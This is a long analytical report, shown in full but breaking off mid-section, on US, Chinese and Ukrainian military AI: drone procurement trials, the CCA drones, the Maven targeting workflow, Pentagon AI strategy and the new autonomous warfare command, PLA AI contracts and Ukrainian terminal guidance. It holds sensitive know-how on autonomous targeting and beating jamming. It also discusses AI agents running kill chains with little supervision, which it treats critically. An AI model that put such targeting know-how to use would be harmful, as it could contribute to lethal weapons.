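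The targets have become less ambitious. The first plan was for about 340,000 drones over two years as the price fell from $5,000 to $2,300 each, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. By February, West and Metz were promising more than 200,000 by January 2028. In June the final target price was about $3,000, according to the Department of War's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department).

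Companies compete for orders in four trials called Gauntlets. The first took place at Fort Benning, Georgia, in February and March 2026. The program invited 25 companies, and eleven won orders. Military operators flew the drones through set missions, including a long-distance strike, an urban strike and a strike with live explosives. They also judged how easy the drones were to use, so a powerful drone that took weeks to learn could rank below a simpler one. Officials cautioned that the ranking showed only how the drones did in these missions and did not establish which were best, according to DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program* (2026).

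A London company, Skycutter, came first with 99.3 points, about 12 ahead of the American company Neros. Skycutter developed its Shrike 10-F drone with SkyFall, a Ukrainian manufacturer, and the two companies had to redesign it without Chinese parts before it could compete. SkyFall makes 123,000 drones a month, according to Skycutter in Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026). At that rate, it would need about a week to make the 30,000 drones that the Pentagon planned to order after the first Gauntlet.

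The Pentagon has said that the 200,000 drones will be "artificial intelligence-enabled". The Shrike gives an idea of what that can mean. One version receives the pilot's commands through up to 20 kilometres of optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot block. Another has a second camera for terminal guidance. A human operator picks a target up to a kilometre away, and the camera then tracks it so that the drone can finish the approach even if jamming cuts the link (Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*).

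On 25 August, the day of the UN and Red Cross appeal, the program's public tracker showed 13,440 drones delivered out of 22,320 ordered. The companies were due to deliver half within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half, but after more than five months only three of the eleven had finished, according to Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*. The delivered total included drones the military had not formally accepted. The tracker listed every drone from Skycutter and two other companies as awaiting inspection.

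Roblin thinks the likely cause is a shortage of parts. US law bars the military from buying drones with certain Chinese components, and American and European factories do not make enough motors, batteries, chips and sensors to replace them. Russia and Ukraine build millions of FPV drones a year mainly because they can use the Chinese parts. The program's managers expected a shortage and hoped that large orders would persuade companies to build parts factories. The plan is reasonable, but as of August the military had ordered more drones than it had received.

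Units had started training with the new weapons. In May a battalion at Joint Base Lewis-McChord, in Washington state, held its first platoon-level live-fire drone strike exercise, in which a Neros Archer drone hit its target (Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Program Qualifies 48 Companies For Gauntlet 2 Trials*).

The drones are improving quickly. In the second Gauntlet, at Fort Carson, Colorado, operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 models. All 11 models that attempted long-distance flights reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24% of drones in the first Gauntlet reached 10. The Pentagon announced the results in September and planned to buy about 60,000 more drones, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). The companies that make them will need twice as many of the same scarce motors and batteries.

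### Uncrewed combat aircraft

At the high end, the Air Force is buying the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), a jet-sized drone meant to fly with crewed fighters. On 17 June 2026 it gave production contracts to both companies that had flown prototypes, General Atomics for the FQ-42 and Anduril for the FQ-44. They are to build at least 150 aircraft between them by the end of the decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* says the contracts came four months early.

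A fighter pilot cannot fly a second jet by hand, so the drone has to fly itself. The pilot gives it a task, such as scouting ahead with its sensors or carrying extra missiles, and software works out the route and keeps it clear of other aircraft. The Air Force has said that a person will authorise any use of weapons. If so, the CCA will not be an autonomous weapon, even though it flies itself.

The aircraft's behavior will depend on software that the Air Force is buying separately. Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are competing to be the main supplier of "mission autonomy", the software that decides how to carry out a task (DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026)). Other companies also have development money, according to Defense One's *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* (2026).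 This arrangement lets the Air Force replace poor software without replacing the jet. As of August 2026, it had ordered the aircraft but had not chosen the main supplier of their mission software.

A General Atomics prototype crashed earlier in 2026, and flights stopped for a month. Timothy Helfrich, an Air Force acquisition official, said the crash had played no role in the choice of companies (Breaking Defense, 2026). Trevithick (2026), in *USAF Orders Both General Atomics' FQ-42 And Anduril's FQ-44 Into Production*, still called the program high-risk and saw big advantages in having two designs, since the Air Force can keep flying one if the other has a serious fault.

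After China paraded several drone models built to fly alongside fighter jets in September 2025, Pentagon officials concluded that the American uncrewed combat aircraft program lagged China's. *The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race*, published by The New York Times in April 2026, attributes this account to three US defence and intelligence officials. Officials also judged that Russia was ahead in building factories for advanced drones, and they pressed American companies to speed up, according to passages from the article that Common Dreams quoted in August. Anduril began production at its new plant near Columbus, Ohio, in March, three months ahead of schedule and three months before it had the Air Force's production contract.

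The finding deserves some weight because officials were admitting a weakness in their own program, but they were also about to ask Congress for a lot of money to fix it. The parade showed that China had built the airframes, but viewers couldn't tell whether the software worked. In the American program, the software is less settled than the airframes.

### Missiles, loitering munitions and drone boats

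Lockheed Martin's Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which the Air Force has had since 2018, is probably the closest thing in the American arsenal to an AI-guided missile. Planners choose a target and an area before launch, and the missile uses its own sensors to find that target among other ships, even if the enemy jams satellite navigation and the radio link. It is an autonomous weapon if planners program it to attack any ship of a certain class, but not if they send it after one ship they have already located.

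The Army wants something similar that it can launch from land. In September 2026 it signed a $1.2 billion contract with Lockheed for a version of its Precision Strike Missile that can hit ships and other moving targets, DefenseScoop reported. A missile aimed at a fixed building needs only coordinates, but a ship may have moved several kilometres by the time the missile arrives, so it has to search for the ship.

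Loitering munitions reached American units well before Replicator. The operator of AeroVironment's Switchblade, which the Pentagon also bought through Replicator, watches the video, picks the target and can call off the attack in the last seconds. Perennial Autonomy, a newer supplier associated with former Google head Eric Schmidt, has sent many of its Bumblebee and Hornet attack drones directly to US units. Roblin reported that in 2026 the Army-led task force that took over the anti-drone half of Replicator gave Perennial a contract worth up to $500 million for those two drones and an interceptor. In August, however, the Drone Dominance tracker listed Perennial as having delivered none of the drones it owed that program, perhaps because it had taken over another company's order.

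Drone boats were further behind. The Navy ran one called Tsunami in a fleet experiment at Key West, Florida, in April 2026, and the House Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would press the Navy's leaders to write a clear strategy for them (Williams (2026), *House lawmakers want the Navy to deploy drone boats faster*). The software still had trouble with basic boat handling. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one drone boat stalled during a test off California and another hit it and ran over its deck.

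### How Maven proposes a target

The Maven Smart System, which is not a weapon, is the most widely used system in this section. It began with Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 because drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Google worked on the project until it withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data company, has been the main contractor since. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is a good public explanation of the system, though it relies partly on Palantir's own documents and demonstrations.

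Maven puts drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted radio signals, intelligence documents and the positions of friendly forces on one map. Before Maven, analysts tracking a truck-mounted missile launcher might have received the drone video, satellite photo and radio intercept on separate terminals, sometimes as printouts. In 2024 the US headquarters for the Middle East was feeding Maven data from 179 sources.

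Next, computer-vision models scan the images and draw a yellow box on the user's screen around any likely launcher. An analyst is supposed to check the label and may reject it, for example because the "launcher" is a logging truck.

If the label stands, a user can turn the detection into a proposed target. A recommendation program then identifies the aircraft, artillery or other weapons within reach and ranks them by factors such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The user compares the options, selects one and can order the strike from the same screen, then watches the video to see the result. Al-Monitor (2026) described a Pentagon demonstration in which the program turned an observed threat into a set of options for a commander.

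Officers can use language models to ask in plain English what has changed in a district since yesterday, to search thousands of earlier detections for a pattern, or to suggest courses of action. Anthropic's Claude has done this work in Maven, although the company and the Pentagon had a dispute in early 2026 over limits on Claude's use.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in March that humans always make the final decision on whether to engage a target (Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*). By his account, Maven is a decision-support system. But the person can have little left to do. Palantir representatives described to the defence publisher Janes a strike in which its software sent the target straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to release the missile. In trials, a soldier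 approved targets on a phone or tablet. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's British defence work, said a person stays involved but a military can choose how much to automate, within the law (Rozouvan, in *Special Report*).

Maven's main benefit is speed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had used more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. That is a very large reduction in staff, even if an exercise is easier than a war. But the comparison covers how fast a small staff can process targets, not how often the targets were right, and a smaller staff has fewer people to notice mistakes.

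Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates that it had about 80,000 a year later, assuming Palantir is right that the number doubles every six months. Army instructors have been preparing a standard eight-hour course for operators (U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*). That may be enough time to learn the menus, but learning when to distrust a yellow box probably takes longer. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make Maven a permanent program with its own budget line, and it requested $2.3 billion for 2027 for Maven and a related system that helps direct fire.

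### The January 2026 AI strategy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth explained the reasoning behind much of this work in a 9 January 2026 memo setting out the department's AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). He ordered the military to become an "AI-first" force and started seven projects, each under one named leader who had six months to show users a first version.

Three of the projects concern how the military will fight. Swarm Forge brings together elite combat units and technology companies to test new ways of fighting with and against AI, and to expand the ones that work. The memo does not specify a number of drones or define a swarm, so the project looks more like a standing competition than a weapon program.

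Agent Network is about AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Hegseth wanted to use them for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. According to CSIS, a person using Maven moves a target from one step to the next. An agent could do this instead, and the person might see only the finished proposal.

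Ender's Foundry is meant to speed up AI-driven simulation to keep the military ahead of enemies who also use AI. The remaining four projects cover intelligence and the department's internal work. One of them, GenAI.mil, gives the department's three million staff access to commercial AI models.

Hegseth wrote in the memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," where alignment means how well an AI system does what its users intend. He wanted the military to have new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and he set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not written into law. The memo applies the same rule of speed to office assistants and to software that helps choose targets. Moving this fast might be sensible for an office assistant, which can be corrected the next day, but it is much harder to defend for targeting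 software.

By August, the Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) had described the administration's approach as "shambolic" and driven more by whim and influence than by principles.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

By June 2026 the programs were split among several organizations. DAWG had the software, the Defense Innovation Unit ran Drone Dominance, the Air Force had its jets, and the military headquarters for Latin America had set up its own autonomous warfare command. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed to combine some of this work in its draft defence bill, finished on 10 June. The bill would create a command for robotics and autonomous systems, responsible for training, doctrine and making different systems work together (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).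 A four-star general would lead it (Novelly, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*, 2026).

When the UN and the Red Cross made their appeal in August, the command was only a proposal in a Senate bill. Hegseth adopted the idea on 30 September, in a speech at the Marine base at Quantico, Virginia. The Autonomous Warfare Command would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Combatant commands direct forces in a region, such as the Middle East, or for a kind of operation, such as cyber warfare. Hegseth said this one would also have "service-like authorities". Special Operations Command already has similar authorities, which let it buy equipment and train people much as the Army or Navy does.

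Hegseth's target date for the command is 1 October 2027, but Congress must pass legislation first. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing for it, led by Owen West, who directs the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief (Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). In an open letter in October, they wrote that "urgency does not excuse imprecision" and promised to give front-line units more say over what to buy and to judge success by how quickly problems in the field get working solutions (*Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026)).

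Without waiting for Congress, the Army had created its own autonomy command by 2 October (Demarest (2026), *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push*). Hegseth said that each service would set up a component of the new Autonomous Warfare Command (Myers and Tucker (2026), *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*). Start-up money for the new command remains in doubt, as Myers warned in October.

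### Who tests the software?

The Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The Senate committee's bill would also require it to make sure that autonomous weapons perform as expected against an enemy who adapts to them, and would require the Pentagon to record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. But the Pentagon's request for 2027 cuts the office's budget by two-thirds, as the Arms Control Association pointed out. Hegseth had already cut its staff by about half in 2025, and his January memo lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials must remove.

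The Gauntlets show how far a drone flies, whether it hits its target and whether soldiers like using it, but they do not fill the gap. Those results cover most of what a buyer needs to know about a drone with a pilot, who can turn away from the wrong truck. For a drone that picks its own target, testers would also need to know how often the software mistakes an ambulance for an army truck in rain, at dusk, or after the enemy paints its trucks white. Measuring this takes thousands of trials with deliberate attempts to fool the system, and the office that would run or check them is losing most of its budget.

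## What is China building?

By August 2026 China had shown the public uncrewed combat aircraft, drone swarms, armed robot dogs, underwater drones and a large aircraft meant to release smaller drones. Outsiders could confirm only a few of these as being in service. Software that finds targets and helps commanders plan is harder to observe, and most of the evidence for it comes from documents in which the military asks companies to build it.

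China publishes few details, so outsiders depend heavily on foreign accounts. The fullest is the US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025). The department is a rival that uses Chinese progress to argue for its own budget, and most of the report's information stops in early 2025.

### Intelligentized warfare

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, uses the term "intelligentized warfare" for war in which AI shapes how forces find the enemy, how commanders decide and how weapons behave. Three CSET researchers treat it as the last of three overlapping phases of modernization, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. A brigade is mechanized when it has tanks, "informatized" when its tanks, drones and headquarters share one map, and intelligentized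 when software analyzes that map and proposes the next move.

The government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon". Its public goal for 2027 is to speed up all three phases together. The Pentagon found that in 2024 the PLA was still working out the theory while experimenting with the technology.

The PLA calls its core concept for a war with the United States multi-domain precision warfare. Suppose an American aircraft carrier is approaching Taiwan. Satellites, coastal radars and drones each detect part of the fleet. Software merges their reports into one picture and looks for a weak point, perhaps the few tanker aircraft that the carrier's fighters need to reach the coast. The software recommends attacking the tankers and a commander decides whether to do it, which makes it a decision-support system much like Maven.

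China already has many of the sensors this would take. At the end of 2024 it had more than 500 satellites able to collect intelligence, by the Pentagon's count, and was fielding some that detect and track objects automatically.

China's legislature adopted the national plan for 2026-2030 in March 2026. According to Nishanth P in *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare*, its military part emphasises AI, uncrewed and autonomous systems, and the networks that connect them. Tang's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* describes it as the first five-year plan under President Xi Jinping to mention unmanned and intelligent warfare as part of building combat forces. But much of the military text repeats earlier plans, which Tang takes as a sign that past reforms fell short. This time the leadership has issued detailed regulations alongside the plan,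 which will make it harder for officers to comply only on paper.

### On parade and in service

| System | What China has shown | Evidence of service by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed combat aircraft | GJ-11 and several newer types at parades | GJ-11 seen flying and at an air base; newer types unconfirmed |
| Drone carriers | First flight of the Jiu Tian | Unconfirmed |
| Truck-launched swarms | Tests on state television | Unconfirmed |
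| Armed robot dogs | Exercises and a parade | Used in exercises, numbers unknown |
| Sea drones | Underwater drones at parades, a drone ship at an air show | Unclear |
| AI-guided missiles | Missiles at parades and air shows | Many guided missiles; use of AI to recognise targets unconfirmed |

China rarely announces which units have which weapons, so "unconfirmed" does not mean that no unit has them.

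The GJ-11, a stealth attack drone shaped like a flying wing, debuted at the National Day parade in October 2019, according to Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China's army to rival the US*. In November 2025 the Chinese air force released video of one flying beside a J-20 stealth fighter, and satellite images from a few months earlier showed several at an air base in Tibet. The video and images are much better evidence than a parade, but they don't show how many GJ-11s China has or how much the drones do without a pilot.

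The newer types are harder to judge because trucks carried them past the stands at the September 2025 parade, and some may have been full-size mock-ups. At the Zhuhai air show in November 2024, China displayed a model of a two-seat J-20 whose crew would direct drones. The Pentagon judged the AI features at Zhuhai to be either aspirational or modest. Most of the developmental systems advertised as using AI still needed people to program fixed targets in advance, fly them remotely or give them extensive instructions. This is useful evidence about 2024, but sales displays reveal little about secret programs, and the technology has had almost two years to improve.

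Foreign militaries regularly see simpler drones in use. Japan's defence ministry has tracked the TB-001, a remotely piloted armed drone, near Okinawa. Satellite images have also shown rows of J-6s, old fighters converted into drones, at airfields across the strait from Taiwan. The J-6s could serve as decoys or crude cruise missiles with hardly any AI, but Taiwan would still have to shoot them down.

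The Jiu Tian is a jet-powered drone with a 25-metre wingspan. It can carry about six tonnes, and state media say this can include a swarm of smaller drones. Small attack drones have short ranges, so a large aircraft can carry them most of the way to their targets. The Jiu Tian first flew in December 2025, but that flight did not show that it could release a swarm in combat. The navy may also launch drones from its first Type 076 amphibious assault ship, which has an electromagnetic catapult and which the Pentagon expects to carry drones. China launched the ship in December 2024.

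State television has shown several tests of drone swarms. In one, broadcast in January 2026, a single soldier supervised more than 200 drones. In March it presented Atlas, a truck-launched system, and reported that one truck carries 48 drones and one command vehicle can control 96. The footage showed drones leaving the launcher and flying in formation, but not whether a person or software chose the targets, so it is unclear from the broadcast whether Atlas is an autonomous weapon.

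Armed robot dogs have probably had more publicity than their military value deserves. In May 2024 Chinese troops took one with a rifle on its back to an exercise in Cambodia, where an operator controlled it remotely. The 2025 parade included larger models, which state media call robot wolves. Their batteries last a few hours at most, and they would probably not survive long on a battlefield full of FPV drones. They make more sense for checking a building or a tunnel before soldiers go in.

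China has a stronger military reason to develop underwater drones. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) describes submarine and anti-submarine warfare as a critical weakness of the Chinese navy, and an earlier CSET study found that PLA laboratories were concentrating on undersea autonomy because the United States had the advantage there. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so a submerged drone has to do most of its work without an operator. That isn't a problem for a drone that only listens for submarines, but one armed with torpedoes would have to either surface for permission to attack or attack without it.

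At the 2025 parade, the navy showed two very large underwater drones, the AJX002 and the HSU100, without explaining what they would carry. The Orca, a 58-metre drone ship, appeared at Zhuhai in 2024. In early 2025, Chinese researchers said they had developed the Feyi, a drone that a submarine can launch and recover and that can move repeatedly between water and air.

China is strongest in missiles, but it is rarely clear what "AI-guided" means for them. In 2016 Wang Changqing, a designer at a state-owned missile company, told China Daily that future Chinese cruise missiles would have a high level of artificial intelligence. The 2024 Zhuhai show included a stealth cruise missile, the CM-98, and a loitering munition, the CM-502X, though weapons exhibited for sale may never enter PLA service. Older Chinese anti-ship missiles such as the YJ-18 already have some of the advertised abilities. They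 switch on a radar near the end of their flight and search for a ship. Like the American Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, they count as autonomous weapons in some uses, even without modern AI.

China's clearest example of an autonomous weapon is therefore the radar-hunting Harpy, which it bought from Israel in the 1990s. At a parade in 2017, China showed a truck-launched drone that looks very much like the Harpy.

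### DeepSeek in tenders and patents

In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that can carry out support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres per hour. The vehicle used a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company best known for large language models. Reuters then reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records to see how China's military was using AI, and The Jerusalem Post published the findings in October 2025.

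Reuters found signs of DeepSeek in a dozen PLA tenders from 2025, while one mentioned Qwen, a rival model from Alibaba. Two dozen of the tenders and patents Reuters reviewed concerned drones that could recognise and track targets and work in formation with little human help. One tender was for robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives.

Tenders show what military units want to buy, and patents describe how a product could work, but neither proves that soldiers have the finished product. Reuters could not establish that all the products had been built or that the robot dogs had been delivered.

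Some results announced by Chinese researchers also call for caution. A team at Xi'an Technological University reported that its DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task it said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this, and the comparison is odd because it gives the planners about 17 seconds per scenario, and no staff plans a battle that way. The system probably can work through far more cases than people can, but if its simulation is wrong about how the enemy will react, that error will affect every assessment.

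Other work is easier to believe because it is narrower. Researchers at Beihang University in Beijing, which is known for military aviation, filed a patent for using DeepSeek to help a swarm decide how to deal with small, slow aircraft, mainly enemy drones. Landship Information Technology, which puts AI in military vehicles, advertised software that identifies targets in satellite images and coordinates with radars and aircraft.

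The US State Department told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and would probably continue to do so. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions. The tenders alone don't show whether the company willingly helped, because anyone can download its models. A PLA unit can run one on its own servers, cut off from the internet, without asking DeepSeek.

The PLA has since reportedly used a wider range of models. In November 2026, two US House committees published findings that the military wanted servers to run DeepSeek and Qwen in a command system, according to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). The committees also described cyberattack training and routine uses such as writing medical records. Their Republican chairmen want tighter limits on Chinese models in the United States, so they had a reason to stress the military connection.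 *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reported that Chinese researchers had also used American models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, to train AI systems for defence.

### Who wins the contracts

For CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They found the notices by keyword search, used language models to sort them and extract the details, and checked a sample by hand. They defined "AI-related" broadly, so the total includes logistics systems and virtual reality as well as autonomous vehicles and vision models.

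Of these notices, 2,090 listed a price. The prices totaled $535.5 million and averaged about $256,000, roughly the price of seven American LUCAS drones. Contracts of this size pay for prototypes, software and research more often than for large numbers of weapons.

The number of notices rose by about a fifth, from 1,039 in May–December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, and their value rose by 12.5%. This is fairly weak evidence of a trend because it covers only two years and the researchers lacked some data for early 2023.

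The new study's count, like CSET's 2021 estimate, leaves out secret contracts. The two totals can't be compared because the 2021 figure was an extrapolation. The new study is more useful for identifying the PLA's suppliers than for measuring its spending.

*China's Military AI Wish List*, a companion study by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals from the same two years. It found that the PLA was seeking AI for every domain of warfare, including programs to support decisions, sharpen sensor readings and combine data from many sources. The Decoder's summary of the researchers' later work also lists uncrewed combat vehicles, ship tracking and deepfakes for disinformation. Much of this is surveillance or decision support rather than weapons.

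### How civilian firms and universities supply the military

The state companies and defence laboratories that have long armed China still lead, with eleven of the top fifteen places in the ranking by McFaul and colleagues. But 1,560 organizations won at least one contract, and of the 338 that won two or more, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. Together these companies won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned enterprises or the research institutions. Two-thirds of them were founded after 2010.

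Some of them surely have hidden ties to the state, as McFaul and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the pattern fits the aim of Xi's military-civil fusion policy, which is to move technology and resources between civilian industry and the armed forces. A company that makes mapping software for cities can bid for a small PLA contract to find vehicles in satellite photographs. If it does the work well, it may gain access to contracts that the PLA never advertises, subsidies, and better profit margins than civilian work offers.

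A few private companies sell finished weapons. With the TB-001, the drone that Japan has tracked, Tengden became one of the first private companies known to have supplied the PLA with a complete military system, according to Defense One (2025).

Universities do similar work. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 14 contracts for AI-related systems in 2023 and 2024, according to OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*. One was for a maritime "kill web", a network that connects many sensors to many weapons so that losing one link does not stop an attack. Others were for tracking fast-moving targets, designing underwater drones quickly and helping swarms respond to changes in radio frequencies.

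The spread of suppliers makes American sanctions less effective. The United States can cut off a large missile company, but most of the newer suppliers that McFaul and colleagues found were not under sanctions, and many sell civilian products. CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* quotes McFaul's view that the range of technologies shows how little the United States can do to constrain China's modernization.

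However, the policy works less smoothly than one would expect from the contract numbers. Tang points out that the new five-year plan calls for better "green channels", or fast routes for civilian technology into the military, after years of similar promises. The leadership would have less need for these channels if the ordinary route worked well.

### China's account of its programs

Chinese officials describe their military policy as defensive and say that weapons must remain under human control. In March 2026 Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesman, criticised American military use of AI and warned against letting algorithms decide who lives and dies. Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China also supports a ban on some autonomous weapons, although it defines them narrowly.

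This position deserves to be taken seriously. The United States used targeting software in its war with Iran, while China has not fought a major war since 1979. Some Chinese programs, such as Beihang's counter-drone work, have an obvious defensive use. The Communist Party also has a strong interest of its own in human control, because it insists on absolute command over the military and so has little reason to want weapons that act unpredictably. *Can the 15th Five-Year Plan Fix the People's Liberation Army's Procurement Bottlenecks?* (Liao and Arostegui, 2026) lists this absolute command among the priorities that the plan reaffirms.

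But Beijing could describe even an invasion of Taiwan as "defensive", because it regards the island as Chinese territory. The Pentagon adds that China's strategy of "active defence" allows offensive and even preemptive operations. A promise of human command can mean that an officer approves each target, or only that an officer decides when to launch the swarm. Jiang's warning about algorithms would rule out some versions of the second, but officials seldom specify which ones.

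### Chips, inexperience and purges

The Pentagon found that limited access to AI accelerators, the chips that train and run large models, still constrained China's AI industry in 2024. Chinese companies have responded by stockpiling foreign chips, buying through shell companies, designing their own and getting more out of weaker ones. Money is probably not the main obstacle, since a consultancy now estimates that China spends more each year on military equipment than the United States, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*.

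Patent applications show that the military has long depended on American hardware. Reuters found 35 applications over two years from PLA academics and defence-linked universities that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chip, which the US barred from export to China in 2022, and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. Some of the Nvidia chips may have reached China before the ban. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, who studied several hundred PLA tenders from 2025, found more contractors promising to use only Chinese hardware. Zhu Qichao, a colonel who leads a research centre at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, told Reuters that the export restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree".

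The chip shortage limits large command systems more than drones. Running large language models for thousands of officers takes many powerful chips, while a drone that only has to tell a truck from a tank can use a small, cheap chip that export controls do much less to block.

The PLA's inexperience is harder to fix. Chinese leaders themselves have a phrase for an army softened by decades of peace, and Jones and colleagues use it as the title of their paper. They interviewed military operators from the United States and countries including Japan, India and Taiwan who have dealt with the PLA, and concluded that it could have serious trouble with dynamic targeting, which means finding and attacking targets that planners did not choose in advance. Intelligentized warfare is supposed to provide software for this task. The interviewees come from China's likely opponents, but the paper also found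 that the PLA had improved in almost every area.

Culver, Czin and Hass (2026) are more impressed, and in *Is China's military as strong as it looks?* they describe a technologically advanced and highly lethal force. Pakistan flew Chinese-made J-10C fighters in combat against India in May 2025. The aircraft did well by most accounts, but this is little evidence of how Chinese commanders would manage hundreds of drones and missiles at once.

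Delegation is a deeper problem. PLA units have both a military commander and a political commissar, who represents the Party, and Jones and colleagues expect this to slow decisions in war. Chinese military writers have complained for years that some officers cannot judge a situation or make decisions on their own. Software that recommends a plan appeals to leaders who doubt their officers, but an officer who is afraid to act without orders may be just as afraid to follow the software's advice.

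Jamming makes the problem worse. A drone that loses its link over the Taiwan Strait can come home, attack a target that someone has already approved, or pick one itself. The Party values control, which gives it a reason to forbid the last option. But the older CSET study suggested that the PLA might build more autonomy into its weapons because its own networks are vulnerable. It is unclear which concern would matter more in a war, and the answer may differ between a cheap attack drone and a missile aimed at an American carrier.

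Purges have removed many of the people who would settle such questions. In October 2023 Li Shangfu lost his post as defence minister, probably over corruption in weapons buying, which he had overseen. By late January 2026 the government had announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the country's most senior general, and Xi and one other man were the only original members still active on the seven-member commission that runs the military. Official newspapers gave corruption and threats to the Party's control among the reasons, according to *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (Tirk, 2026).

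Corruption may damage AI programs more than the loss of any one general. Jones and colleagues list falsified training certificates and evaluation reports among the problems that could weaken the PLA in war. If a unit invents the results of a drone exercise, engineers may use them to train the next version of the software, and commanders will trust it more than they should. The purges could eventually reduce such fraud. The Pentagon expects them to hurt readiness at first, but thinks they may leave China with a more disciplined and capable military.

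## What is Ukraine building?

In August 2026 people still flew most of Ukraine's attack drones by hand, but software steered a growing number of them for the last few hundred metres. Ukraine also used AI to search drone video for targets, guide interceptors toward Russian drones and navigate on flights deep into Russia. Its ground robots mainly carried supplies forward and wounded soldiers back.

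### Jamming and a shortage of soldiers

A remotely flown drone depends on two radio signals, the pilot's commands going out and video coming back. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, and if the noise is strong enough, the pilot loses control, video or both.

Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, interviewed Ukrainian officers and Ukrainian and American manufacturers for CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025). She reports that Russia uses large transmitters to disrupt signals across wide areas and small portable ones to protect a single tank or gun out to 200 or 300 metres. An FPV drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour covers that last stretch in about ten seconds, and the pilot tends to lose control of it during those seconds, when steering matters most.

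Drones also lose their links for reasons other than Russian jamming. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who then commanded Ukraine's drone forces, said that Ukrainian jamming often interfered with Ukrainian drones. A drone that drops behind a hill or a row of houses also loses contact with its pilot. Even a working link can lag by two or three seconds, and in that time a truck at 60 kilometres per hour moves 30 to 50 metres.

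The American company Skydio designed its X2 drone to US military requirements dating from the early 2010s. The drone used fixed frequencies that Russian units could easily jam, and it performed badly enough in Ukraine to damage Skydio's reputation there. Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 while working on the X2's successor.

Ukraine also has fewer soldiers than Russia. Officers and manufacturers told Bondar that they wanted machines to replace people in direct combat wherever possible, though nobody had written a strategy for this by early 2025. Software also helps with the shortage of pilots. Flying an FPV drone by hand takes many hours of practice, but a soldier can learn to use the guidance functions in half an hour to a day.

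### From the pilot's mark to impact

Terminal guidance takes over before the drone enters a jammed area. The pilot flies by hand until the target appears on the video, checks what it is, and marks it. With a widely used module from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, the pilot marks the target by flipping one switch, and a red square appears around it.

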